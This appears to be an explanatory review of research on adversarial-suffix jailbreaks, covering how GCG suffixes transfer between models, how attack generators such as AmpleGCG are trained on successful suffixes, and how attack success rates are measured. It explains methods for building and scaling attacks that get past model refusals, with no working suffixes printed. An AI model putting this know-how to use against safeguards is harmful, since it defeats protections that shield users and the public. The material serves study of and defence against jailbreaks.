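# Whether fine-tuning on adversarial prompts broadens jailbreaks on other models

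## What is being asked, and how jailbreak success is counted

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples to shift its behaviour in the direction they want. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those rated well. Among other things, the model learns to refuse harmful requests, so it will explain how a vaccine works but decline to help make a virus more contagious.

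A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker as transforming a harmful request that the model refuses into a prompt that serves the same end. The attacker may wrap the request in a story, translate it, or spread it over several turns of conversation. The attacker may also leave the request unchanged and add an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string found by automated search. Suffixes are convenient for research because a computer can generate them in bulk. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 for each of four models.

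Suffix search works because refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that most of what safety training changed in Llama and Gemma models was in the first few tokens of the answer. Even a model with no safety training tends to continue safely once its answer starts with words of refusal. Suffix search relies on the reverse, that a safety-trained model tends to comply once its answer starts by agreeing to help. The search tests candidate strings and keeps the ones that make such an opening more probable. Zou and colleagues published the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023.

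That kind of search needs the model's internal numbers. Anyone can read them in an open model, whose weights are free to download, but companies generally withhold them for commercial models. Attackers therefore often develop a suffix on an open model (the surrogate) and then try it on the model they want to attack (the target). An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on.

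Someone who already has a set of adversarial prompts can fine-tune a model on them. Whether this has a broader effect than the prompts themselves did depends largely on which model they train and what it learns to produce.

### One data set, three uses

In an invented example, a laboratory has kept 1,000 records from a suffix search on a small open model. Each record holds a harmful request (say, for a phishing email aimed at hospital staff), a suffix that got past the model's refusal, and the model's answer. The laboratory can fine-tune on these records in three ways.

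| Model | Text it receives in training | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | The request | The suffix |
| Surrogate or target | The request with the suffix | The answer |
| Model under defence | The request with the suffix | A refusal |

An attack generator is a language model trained to write adversarial prompts. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 records, it can propose a suffix for a request for which nobody has run a suffix search, and hundreds more with little compute. It doesn't need to answer harmful requests itself. Ideally, it has learned what working suffixes have in common.

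Fine-tuning the surrogate changes the model on which the attack runs. If the laboratory replaces the recorded answers with answers from a commercial target, the surrogate behaves more like that target, and a suffix search on it better approximates a search on the target. If the laboratory keeps the harmful answers, the surrogate only becomes more likely to comply. An attacker with the right access could also fine-tune the target, but Xu and colleagues leave such attackers out of their survey because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. This seems sensible, because a target retrained to comply is no longer the model its developer released, and its compliance is weak evidence about the original. Whether prompts developed on the altered model also work on unaltered ones is a separate question about transfer.

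The last use of the same prompts is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it behaves safely under them. In the simplest case, the developer pairs each attack with a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adversarial training as an important approach to limiting misuse, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it "a standard but flawed defense". Here the developer wants fewer jailbreaks on the trained model itself. A refusal learned by one model does not protect another, and Xu and colleagues list this among the main drawbacks of fine-tuning as a defence, since every model has to be fine-tuned separately.

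Fine-tuning gives the surrogate and the defended model the same inputs but different answers, which should make the surrogate easier to attack and the defended model harder to attack. Saying only that researchers "fine-tuned on jailbreaks" therefore doesn't specify which effect to expect.

### New requests, new attack types, new models

Breadth is success on requests, attack types or models that were absent from training. An attacker succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, and a defender succeeds when the model stays safe. Researchers often use the same word, "generalisation" or "transfer", for all three kinds of breadth, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one kind for evidence for another.

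Breadth over requests is the easiest to test. The laboratory trains its generator on 900 of the records and counts how many of 100 held-out requests the new suffixes unlock. This breadth is also easy to overrate, because the 100 may be near copies of the 900 or may just be easy to unlock. Ball and colleagues took suffixes developed for one request, tried them on others in the same model, and found that certain requests were unlocked far more often than the rest. Some suffixes failed on the request they were developed for but worked on different ones. A high success rate on new requests therefore depends partly on which requests the tester chose.

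Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types by how they work. These include searches guided by a model's internal signals, surface edits such as reordering words, human-designed persuasion and role-play, and conversations that steer the model gradually over many turns. A generator trained only on suffixes will normally write more suffixes, even if it can handle many different requests.

The distinction matters more for defence. A model trained to refuse the 1,000 recorded prompts might learn only to refuse prompts with an unreadable suffix. It would then score perfectly on new requests with new suffixes, but still comply with a fluent piece of fiction written for the same purpose. Researchers check for this with a held-out attack, a type of attack that they exclude from the defender's training and use only for testing. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker develops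 it against the particular defence. Both tests also require a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a useless model that refuses everything would pass both.

Breadth across models is called transfer, which means that a jailbreak developed on one model also works on another. Suffixes sometimes transfer, although the search tunes them to one model's internals and a model with different training data has no obvious reason to react the same way. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes developed on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes developed on Qwen worked on Llama. A single success rate for transfer between the two models would hide this difference.

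None of the three implies another. A suffix may make one model comply with every request because of a quirk in that model's training, yet do nothing on the next model. Another may get ten models to write the phishing email but fail with every other request. Ball and colleagues use "intra-model transfer" for new requests on the same model and "inter-model transfer" for a new model with either the old request or a new one. When both the model and the request are new, we cannot tell from a failure which of the two caused it.

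### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one attempt, within a stated number, counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name sounds like the fraction of attacks that work, but researchers usually count the fraction of requests on which the attacker eventually got an answer. Usage also varies. Ball and colleagues, for example, compute the rate for a single suffix, as the share of requests it unlocks.

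The stated number of attempts does much of the work. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% after ten attempts and about 98% after 200. This increase comes only from repetition, since the attack and the model stay the same.

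Some published comparisons have given one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a new method scored 89% on a Llama 2 chat model and GCG scored 31%. The new method's score was based on 392 answers per request, and GCG's on one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%.

Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each, in their original wording and at an ordinary randomness setting. A language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An attack generator that gets 100 tries per request has to beat a baseline like this before its success can be credited to its training.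 The number of tries also matters when interpreting figures for prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions conflicting with those of its developer or user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attackers succeeded within ten tries about half the time against major models released up to July 2025.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide. Suppose there are 100 requests and the average success probability is 2% per attempt. If every request has a 2% chance, 200 attempts on each will unlock about 98 of them. If ten requests have a 20% chance and the other ninety have none, the average is still 2%, but 200 attempts unlock only those ten, and 2,000 attempts unlock no more. In the second case, a run of failures on one request is a strong sign that the next attempt will fail too.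 When requests differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates how many of them this kind of repetition unlocks.

Measured data fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that in repeated attacks on 159 harmful requests, each individual request behaved as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all requests usually improved much more slowly, because a small fraction of requests had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate that after many attempts N, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly as N^−α, where a small α means many hard-to-break requests. With α at 0.4, a value they use in simulation, ten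 times as many attempts remove only about 60% of the remaining failures.

This spread can change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random edits to the request did worse than the ADV-LLM method on one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

Attempts may also resemble each other. If a generator has learned only one trick, its 200 suffixes are all versions of that trick, and a target that resists one will probably resist most of them. In the extreme case, the prompt never changes and the target always gives its most probable answer, so all 200 attempts give the same result. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) treats a figure for many attempts as meaningful only if the attempts differ through randomness in the prompt or in the target and its defences. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accordingly counts rewordings of a request separately from repeated answers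 to the same rewording.

Attackers who read each refusal and revise their prompt violate the assumption in the opposite direction. Their later attempts can be more likely to succeed than their earlier ones, so the formula may underestimate the risk.

Counting jailbreak successes requires a judge to decide which answers qualify. The judge can be a person, a classifier, a language model with written instructions, or a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as success. In the definition Xu and colleagues use, the judge receives the answer and the original harmful request and decides whether the answer fulfils the request. It does not receive the jailbreak prompt, whose wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

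The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, scored translation attacks at 96.0% with a phrase list and 2.7% with a language model. Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because each one is another chance for the judge to count a harmless answer as harmful. If a judge made that mistake at random on one harmless answer in 200, then with 200 attempts per request it would report an attack success rate of about 63% against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

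## How well suffixes transfer with no fine-tuning

Suffix search, without training a model on the results, already produces some suffixes that work on new requests and new models. Only success beyond that baseline can be attributed to fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about how well these suffixes transfer, partly because they have tested them on different targets and allowed different numbers of attempts.

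### The 2023 claim

The belief that suffixes transfer well goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a single suffix that would make two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers, comply with 25 harmful requests. Two runs gave two suffixes, and for a third they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model, to the search. They then tested all three suffixes on commercial models with 388 requests that the search had not used. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered.

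| Target | Bare request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column has the best-known figures and counts a request as unlocked if any of up to four prompts worked (the three suffixes and a fourth made by joining them). Elsewhere in the paper, the rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A single short suffix unlocked between 29% and 47% of requests on the two GPT models, still far above the rate for the bare request.

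PaLM-2 was given more attempts because its answers varied from one try to the next. Zou and colleagues checked eight answers for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so the 66.0% success rate is based on up to 32 answers per request. If those answers were independent, a 3.3% chance of success on each would produce that rate. Repetition can't fully explain the result, though, because the bare requests had a 0% success rate on PaLM-2.

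Transfer also depended on the choice of surrogate. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from almost zero to more than a third of requests, but did not raise it on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. This was an early version of the idea that attacks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They also found that, in one run, transfer to the commercial models improved over the first half of the search and then declined, although the suffix kept getting better at its objective on the surrogates.

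All five targets are now several generations old, so these rates describe past models. They also come from a handful of suffixes tested on commercial systems whose filters and later changes outsiders could not inspect.

### Thirteen open models

In 2025, Meade, Patel and Reddy ran a wider test in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* ("trigger" is their word for a suffix). They used 13 open models, so they knew exactly what they were attacking. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were trained with preference optimisation. Preference optimisation methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had no such safety training and had mostly learned by imitating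 example answers.

Meade and colleagues repeated the search on the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, and made three suffixes for each combination. They searched and tested on the same 25 requests. These came from a version of the 2023 request set that other researchers had shortened because it was repetitive (25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb"). Because the requests stayed the same, a failure on another model must come from the model.

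They measured the rise in the attack success rate over the bare request:

rise = max(0, rate with the suffix − rate without it).

If a model gives harmful answers to 30% of bare requests and 34% of requests with a suffix, the suffix has added only four percentage points, even though 34% alone looks like a moderately successful attack. Correcting for the bare-request rate matters most for weakly trained models, which answer many harmful requests anyway. If a suffix makes a model refuse more often, the formula gives zero instead of a negative number, so the averages, if anything, slightly overstate the attack's effect.

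The suffixes transferred poorly. Those developed on Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. None of these three targets had been trained with preference optimisation. On the six targets that had, the average rise was close to zero for every combination. Meade and colleagues got similarly inconsistent results with two other search methods, one of which produces fluent text instead of gibberish.

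Developing suffixes on the better-defended models did not help. Suffixes developed on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Many barely worked even on the model they were developed on. Three suffixes developed on the 13B model achieved an average rise of only four points on that model. This makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about transfer, since a suffix that fails on its source model has little effect to transfer. A stronger search might find suffixes that do transfer, and Meade and colleagues say they do not claim that no such suffixes exist.

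Their findings are consistent with the 2023 data. When they copied the earlier set-up, they got similar rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, and no transfer to Llama 2, for which the 2023 paper gave no transfer rate. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. The disagreement is mainly about which models a claim of "transfer" should cover, and their answer is more convincing because they tested a wider range of models.

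### Preference optimisation and imitation

Meade and colleagues then asked whether the way a developer aligns a model explains the gap. They used several models aligned by fine-tuning alone, meaning the models learned to refuse by imitating examples. They made one of these, DistilLlama2-7B, by training the base version of Llama 2 on answers from the safety-trained chat version.

On ordinary harmful requests, the copy looked about as safe as the original. Across five sets of requests, it gave harmful answers less often on average than one of the Starling models. But it had not acquired the original's resistance to suffixes and was much easier to attack. Early in a search run directly on each model, the suffixes had already raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more on the models aligned by fine-tuning alone, but had not raised it at all on Llama 2 or Starling. Some of the imitation-trained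 models, such as Koala and Saferpaca-7B, were also clearly more vulnerable to suffixes developed on other models.

The one controlled comparison is evidence against the idea that preference optimisation makes models robust. Meade and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data twice, once by imitation and once with DPO, and the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model was too small or the data insufficient for DPO to work well. That may be right, but the six robust models also differ from the others in their data, and several had been tested extensively by people trying to break them. Any of these factors could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a success rate on lightly trained targets is a poor guide to transfer to models with more thorough safety training.

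The same suffixes did much better on new requests than on new models. On the four imitation-trained models for which Meade and colleagues report this test in most detail, suffixes developed on 25 requests had a larger effect on 25 unseen ones from the same collection. They also worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which were not used in the search. Zou and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023, with one suffix developed on 25 requests unlocking 98% of 100 new ones on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. An attack generator that succeeds on unseen requests may therefore be doing no more than a single suffix can do without fine-tuning. However, the test requests were similar in length and often in style, and Meade and colleagues caution that longer requests might be harder to unlock.

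The judge was Llama Guard, a classifier that flags harmful answers. It does not check whether an answer is relevant to the prompt, so abusive nonsense could count as a success. This leniency probably makes the near-zero results on the robust models more reliable, since a stricter judge would be unlikely to count more successes.

### What successful suffixes have in common

Neither of these experiments used enough suffixes to show why some transfer more widely than others. Ball and colleagues had enough to study this, because they ran 100 searches for each of 100 requests on each of Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not developed for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

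They looked for an explanation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. Averaging the activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones gives a "refusal direction". Earlier researchers had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Write v for the refusal direction, a for the activations on the bare request and a′ for the activations once the suffix is there. The suffix's push is then

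push = a·v − a′·v,

where the dot product measures how far the activations lie along v. If a phishing request scores 8 on its own and 3 with a suffix, the push is 5, and the model's internal state has moved that far from refusal.

Of the suffix properties Ball and colleagues tested, push had the strongest link with success. Their regression accounted for some requests and suffixes having higher success rates overall. When push was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 13 on Qwen, 18 on Vicuna, 35 on Llama 2 and 3.6 on Llama 3.2. A shift in the activations at right angles to the refusal direction was also linked to success when considered alone, but its effect was smaller and changed sign between models when the properties were put into one regression. On three of the four models,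 requests that already lay further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak.

How similar the old and new requests were in meaning mattered much less. The same increase in similarity never quite doubled the odds, and similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. A suffix found for a phishing email is thus only slightly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. If this also holds for generated suffixes, success on a completely new topic is weak evidence that a generator has learned to adapt its suffixes to the request, because it may only have learned to write suffixes with a large push.

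Nearly all of this concerns new requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues examined transfer between models for only one pair, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push again correlated with success. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no property had a statistically significant effect. The results are also only correlations, and measuring push requires access to a model's activations, so they are more useful for explaining a success afterwards than for predicting one on a closed model.

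### Transfer rates for other jailbreaks

Transfer rates for other kinds of jailbreak give a sense of what counts as high for suffixes. In May 2026 Xu and colleagues developed prompts with 13 attack methods on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tried them on three others (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). Average transfer ranged from 3.7% for CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, which adjusts both wording and individual tokens using the probabilities a model assigns to its output. The median across the 13 methods was 22.9%.

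Xu and colleagues did not test plain GCG suffixes, so their figures do not measure how well those suffixes transfer to the newer targets. The figures are also not comparable with those of Meade and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues report the raw success rate without subtracting the rate for bare requests.

They also divide each method's success rate on the target by its rate on the source. For three methods the average ratio was above one, so the prompts worked better on models they were not developed for. DrAttack had the highest ratio, 2.62, but its average transfer rate was only 11.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute such ratios to sources with stronger safety training than the targets. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. A good transfer result may therefore reflect an easy target. A ratio can also be high just because the attack rarely succeeded on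 the source.

### Selection can look like training

A few suffixes may account for most of the successful transfers behind an average rate. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that under 10% of suffixes work widely across requests and models, even though the search used only one model and one request. However, they chose the best of 50 suffixes on the same requests they scored it on, and even then transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed relatively low.

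This result can be reconciled with the 13-model test, in which Meade and colleagues averaged over only three suffixes for each combination of source models. If one suffix in ten works widely, there is a 73% chance that none of three random suffixes will. The true share may have been different for their suffixes, which came from searches over 25 requests, but a sample of three is too small to rule out rare successes. The results don't conflict for Llama 2, where both groups found little transfer.

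When only a few suffixes transfer well, the effect of fine-tuning is hard to measure. Suppose that, of 50 suffixes, four work on 60% of new requests and the other 46 work on 5%, for an average of 9.4%. Keeping only the best four raises the success rate more than sixfold without any training. Attack generators such as AmpleGCG learn from suffixes that have already succeeded, so their training data has been filtered in a similar way. If such a generator beats the average suffix, the improvement could come from the filtering, with the model doing little more than reproducing the suffixes it was trained on.

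Luck inflates the result further when researchers use the same requests to choose a suffix and to score it. Suppose 50 equally good suffixes are tested on 25 requests, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting the model to comply with any given request. There is a 58% chance that at least one suffix will score 40% or more, but its score would fall to about 20% on new requests.

A fair comparison would therefore give plain search the same help as the generator. The researcher would collect as many suffixes from plain search as the generator was trained on, pick the best using one set of requests and models, and test them on another, allowing both methods the same number of attempts. Training has broadened the generator's attacks only if the generator wins this comparison.

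## Attack generators trained on successful suffixes

Liao and Sun (2024) ran the most direct early test of whether training on suffixes gives broader attacks than searching for them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on pairs of a harmful request and a suffix that had made a model comply with it, then used the resulting generator, AmpleGCG, to write suffixes for new requests. Developers have since replaced all the models attacked in the study, so the success rates don't describe current systems, but the comparison between the generator and plain search is still informative.

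### Training data from discarded suffixes

GCG tries many candidate suffixes at each step but returns only the one with the best score. Liao and Sun found that this discards most of the suffixes that work. GCG scores a suffix by how probable it makes the whole agreeing opening, so a suffix can score well even though the first word of that opening is still improbable. The model then starts with an apology and refuses. Many candidates with worse scores succeed.

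Liao and Sun kept every candidate suffix, which gave them many thousands of attempts per request instead of one. Without any training, this raised the attack success rate on 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77%. The requests that succeeded had an average of more than 12,000 different working suffixes each.

Liao and Sun used the extra suffixes as training data. They ran the search separately on each of 445 requests from AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. For 318 of them, the search found suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and others that worked on Vicuna-7B. Taking up to 200 successful suffixes per request gave 58,111 training pairs for the Llama 2 generator. The search had failed on Llama 2 for the other 127 requests, and they put 56 of these in the test set.

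### Success on new requests

The test set had 100 AdvBench requests, none of them among the 318. Liao and Sun also used MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that other researchers had written as questions instead of commands. It covers topics such as defamation and tax fraud that AdvBench mostly lacks. The table gives the percentage of requests unlocked on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Source of suffixes | Attempts per request | All 100 test requests | The 56 hard ones | MaliciousInstruct |
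|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on each request, best suffix | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Search on each request, all candidates | 192,000 | 16 | 0 | – |
| Search on several requests at once, best suffix | 1 | 39 | 27 | 39 |
| Search on several requests at once, many kept | 257 | 94 | 80 | 80 |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99 | – | 99 |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99 | – | – |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | – |

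With 200 attempts, the generator succeeded on 99 of the 100 test requests, including at least 55 of the 56 hard ones. Liao and Sun contrast this with 0% for the search on each request, but that result was guaranteed because they chose the 56 requests on which that search had failed. The same choice also lowers the 16% in the second row.

A search for suffixes that work on several requests at once is a fairer baseline. Liao and Sun kept 257 suffixes from such a search, and these worked on 94 of the 100 test requests. The generator succeeded on 99 with the same number of attempts. The gap may be larger than five requests, because the search's two success rates are inconsistent. A rate of 80% on the 56 hard requests means 11 failures, but 94% overall means only six. If the 80% is right, the search succeeded on at most 89 of the 100.

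The MaliciousInstruct result is better evidence that training helped. The requests differed from the generator's training data in both form and topic, but the generator still succeeded on 99% of them with 200 attempts, while the searched suffixes succeeded on 80% with 257.

The generated suffixes led because they differed more from one another, so they were less likely to fail on the same requests. Individually, they worked less often. About 30 of the 257 searched suffixes worked on a typical test request, compared with about 12 of 257 generated ones. On Vicuna, 55 of 87 searched suffixes worked, compared with 37 of 100 generated ones. Variety also mattered when the generator stayed the same. When Liao and Sun drew 1,000 suffixes from it by ordinary random sampling, only 208 were distinct, and they unlocked 94% of requests. A sampling method that discourages repetition unlocked 99% with 200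 suffixes.

Once trained, the model also generates suffixes quickly, at about four seconds for 200, but producing its training data is slow. Searching separately on each of the 100 test requests took 122 hours in total, and at that pace the 445 requests behind the training set would have taken about 540 hours. The search that produced the 257 suffixes took six hours.

### What stricter judges found

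Liao and Sun counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase and a classifier called Beaver-Cost flagged it. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that this classifier often flagged harmless answers, such as an explanation of a piece of computer code. They scored AmpleGCG again, counting a success only if a second, stricter classifier agreed. With 200 attempts, its success rate fell from 99% to 90% on the AdvBench test requests and from 99% to 91% on MaliciousInstruct. They did not re-score the 257 searched suffixes, so the size of the generator's lead under the stricter rule is unknown.

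*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-tested AmpleGCG under harder conditions. It restored the targets' default system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the request) and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged the answer detailed and useful. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG succeeded on 17% of all 520 AdvBench requests with one attempt and 75% with 50. On MaliciousInstruct, it succeeded on 2% with one attempt and 44% with 50.

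The 520 requests include the 318 that AmpleGCG trained on, so part of the drop from 75% to 44% probably comes from adding requests it had not seen. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival generator, ADV-LLM, which learns from its own successful attempts instead of GCG's, but its success rate also fell, from 94% to 60% on the same target. AmpleGCG clearly works across a broad range of requests, but a 99% success rate after 200 attempts overstates that breadth.

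### Success on new open models

Liao and Sun tested transfer by trying suffixes from the Llama 2 generator on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. With 100 attempts, the generator succeeded on an average of 72% of requests across the two models, against 56% for the 257 searched suffixes. Its advantage came from Vicuna, where it succeeded on 57% of requests and the searched suffixes on 19%, even though the searched suffixes had more than twice as many attempts. On Mistral, the searched suffixes did slightly better (93% against 87%).

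The Mistral figures are also hard to interpret because Liao and Sun did not subtract the share of requests that the model answers even without a suffix. Meade and colleagues later made this correction in their own tests. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. When Sun and colleagues gave the same generator 50 attempts on Mistral, 96% of requests got an answer without a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged an answer to be harmful and useful for only 39%.

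Attacks did not transfer in the other direction. Liao and Sun trained another generator on suffixes developed on Vicuna, and 100 attempts with it unlocked none of the test requests on Llama 2. The 88 suffixes they kept from a search on Vicuna had also unlocked none, so in this case training on a large number of suffixes did not create transfer that the search lacked. Liao and Sun suspect the cause is that Vicuna had little safety training, while Llama 2 went through repeated attack testing and reinforcement learning.

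Training a generator only on suffixes that had worked on both Llama 2 and Vicuna got around the problem, and the generator did well on both models. With 200 attempts, it also got Mistral, the only unseen model in that test, to comply with 98% of requests. The 158 suffixes found by a search on the same two models achieved 90%.

### How much of the gain on GPT models came from training

For the GPT models, Liao and Sun trained a separate generator on suffixes for 140 requests. Each suffix had worked on all four of the Vicuna and Guanaco models they used as surrogates. They compared the generator with a search on the same four models, using 50 of the 100 test requests. The table gives the number of requests unlocked, with the percentage in brackets.

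| Source of suffixes | Attempts per request | GPT-3.5-0125 | GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, best suffix | 1 | 6 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| Search, many kept | 140 | 28 (56%) | 1 (2%) |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 46 (92%) | 3 (6%) |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 49 (98%) | 6 (12%) |

On GPT-3.5, the success rate is 80 percentage points higher with 200 suffixes from the generator than with a single searched suffix. Keeping 140 searched suffixes instead of one accounts for 44 of those points and doesn't require training a generator.

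The other 36 points can't all be due to training either, because the generator had 60 more attempts per request. This is a mild case of the mismatched comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. We can roughly correct for it by treating attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. Unlocking 56% of requests in 140 attempts then implies a success probability of about 0.6% per attempt, and 200 attempts at that rate would unlock 69%. That figure is likely too high for the search, because requests differ in difficulty and suffixes from one search resemble each other. The extra attempts therefore explain at most about 13 of the 36 points, leaving about 23.

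The 23-point margin is uncertain because the test used only 50 requests. The search succeeded on 28 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%. If its true rate were at the top of that interval, it would reach about 81% with 200 attempts, which is also the bottom of the interval for the generator's 92%. The generator probably outperformed the search on GPT-3.5, but the margin could be much smaller or larger than 23 points.

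Some of the remaining advantage may come from filtering, because Liao and Sun trained the generator only on suffixes that had worked on all four surrogates but chose the searched suffixes by their score in the search. According to Kumar and colleagues, the figures for the single searched suffix come from the lenient classifier alone, although Liao and Sun describe adding two stricter judges for this experiment. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the search figures may be too high and the generator's lead may be larger than reported.

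On GPT-4, the difference between 2% and 6% is two requests. The confidence interval for three successes in 50 requests is about 2% to 16%, so we can't tell from the data whether the generator was better than the search. Doubling the attempts to 400 doubled the number of unlocked requests to six, about what the formula predicts from repetition alone. Mistakes by the judge could also affect such low rates. The three successes came from 10,000 answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 3,300 would have produced about as many. Liao and Sun read the flagged answers themselves, which makes this explanation less likely.

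They report their best-known result, a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5-0125, for a variant that adds a fixed phrase to every suffix. With 50 requests, a single run can give 98% or 100% but not 99%, and the paper doesn't explain the figure. The 92% is a better guide to how the generator performs without that phrase.

The choice of surrogates seems to matter a lot for these targets. When Sun and colleagues tried the generator trained on Llama 2 suffixes, 50 attempts succeeded on 23% of requests to GPT-3.5-0125 and 3% to GPT-4 Turbo. Having fewer attempts can't explain the whole gap on GPT-3.5, because if 200 attempts succeed on 92% of requests, 50 attempts of the same quality should succeed on at least 47%. The rest must come from their stricter judge, the different requests or the different training suffixes.

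### More training data and a stricter filter

Kumar and colleagues then built an improved generator, AmpleGCG-Plus. For Llama 2, they trained it on every successful suffix instead of at most 200 per request, and used a stricter classifier to decide which suffixes had succeeded. This raised the number of training pairs from about 58,000 to about five million for the same 318 requests.

With 100 attempts per request, the new generator jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of the AdvBench test requests, counting only successes on which two judges agreed. The old generator reached 81% with 100 attempts and needed 200 to reach 90%, so the additional training helped about as much as doubling the attempts. The new generator's lead shrank from nine percentage points at 100 attempts to four at 400. The improvement on MaliciousInstruct was larger, from 79% to 96% with 100 attempts. This suggests that training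 on more suffixes for the same requests can help a generator succeed on a wider range of requests.

The results on GPT models were mixed. Kumar and colleagues used 50 requests and 200 attempts, with and without a fixed phrase added to each suffix.

| Target | AmpleGCG | AmpleGCG-Plus | AmpleGCG, phrase added | AmpleGCG-Plus, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 22% |
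| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 24% | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 18% | 14% | 18% |

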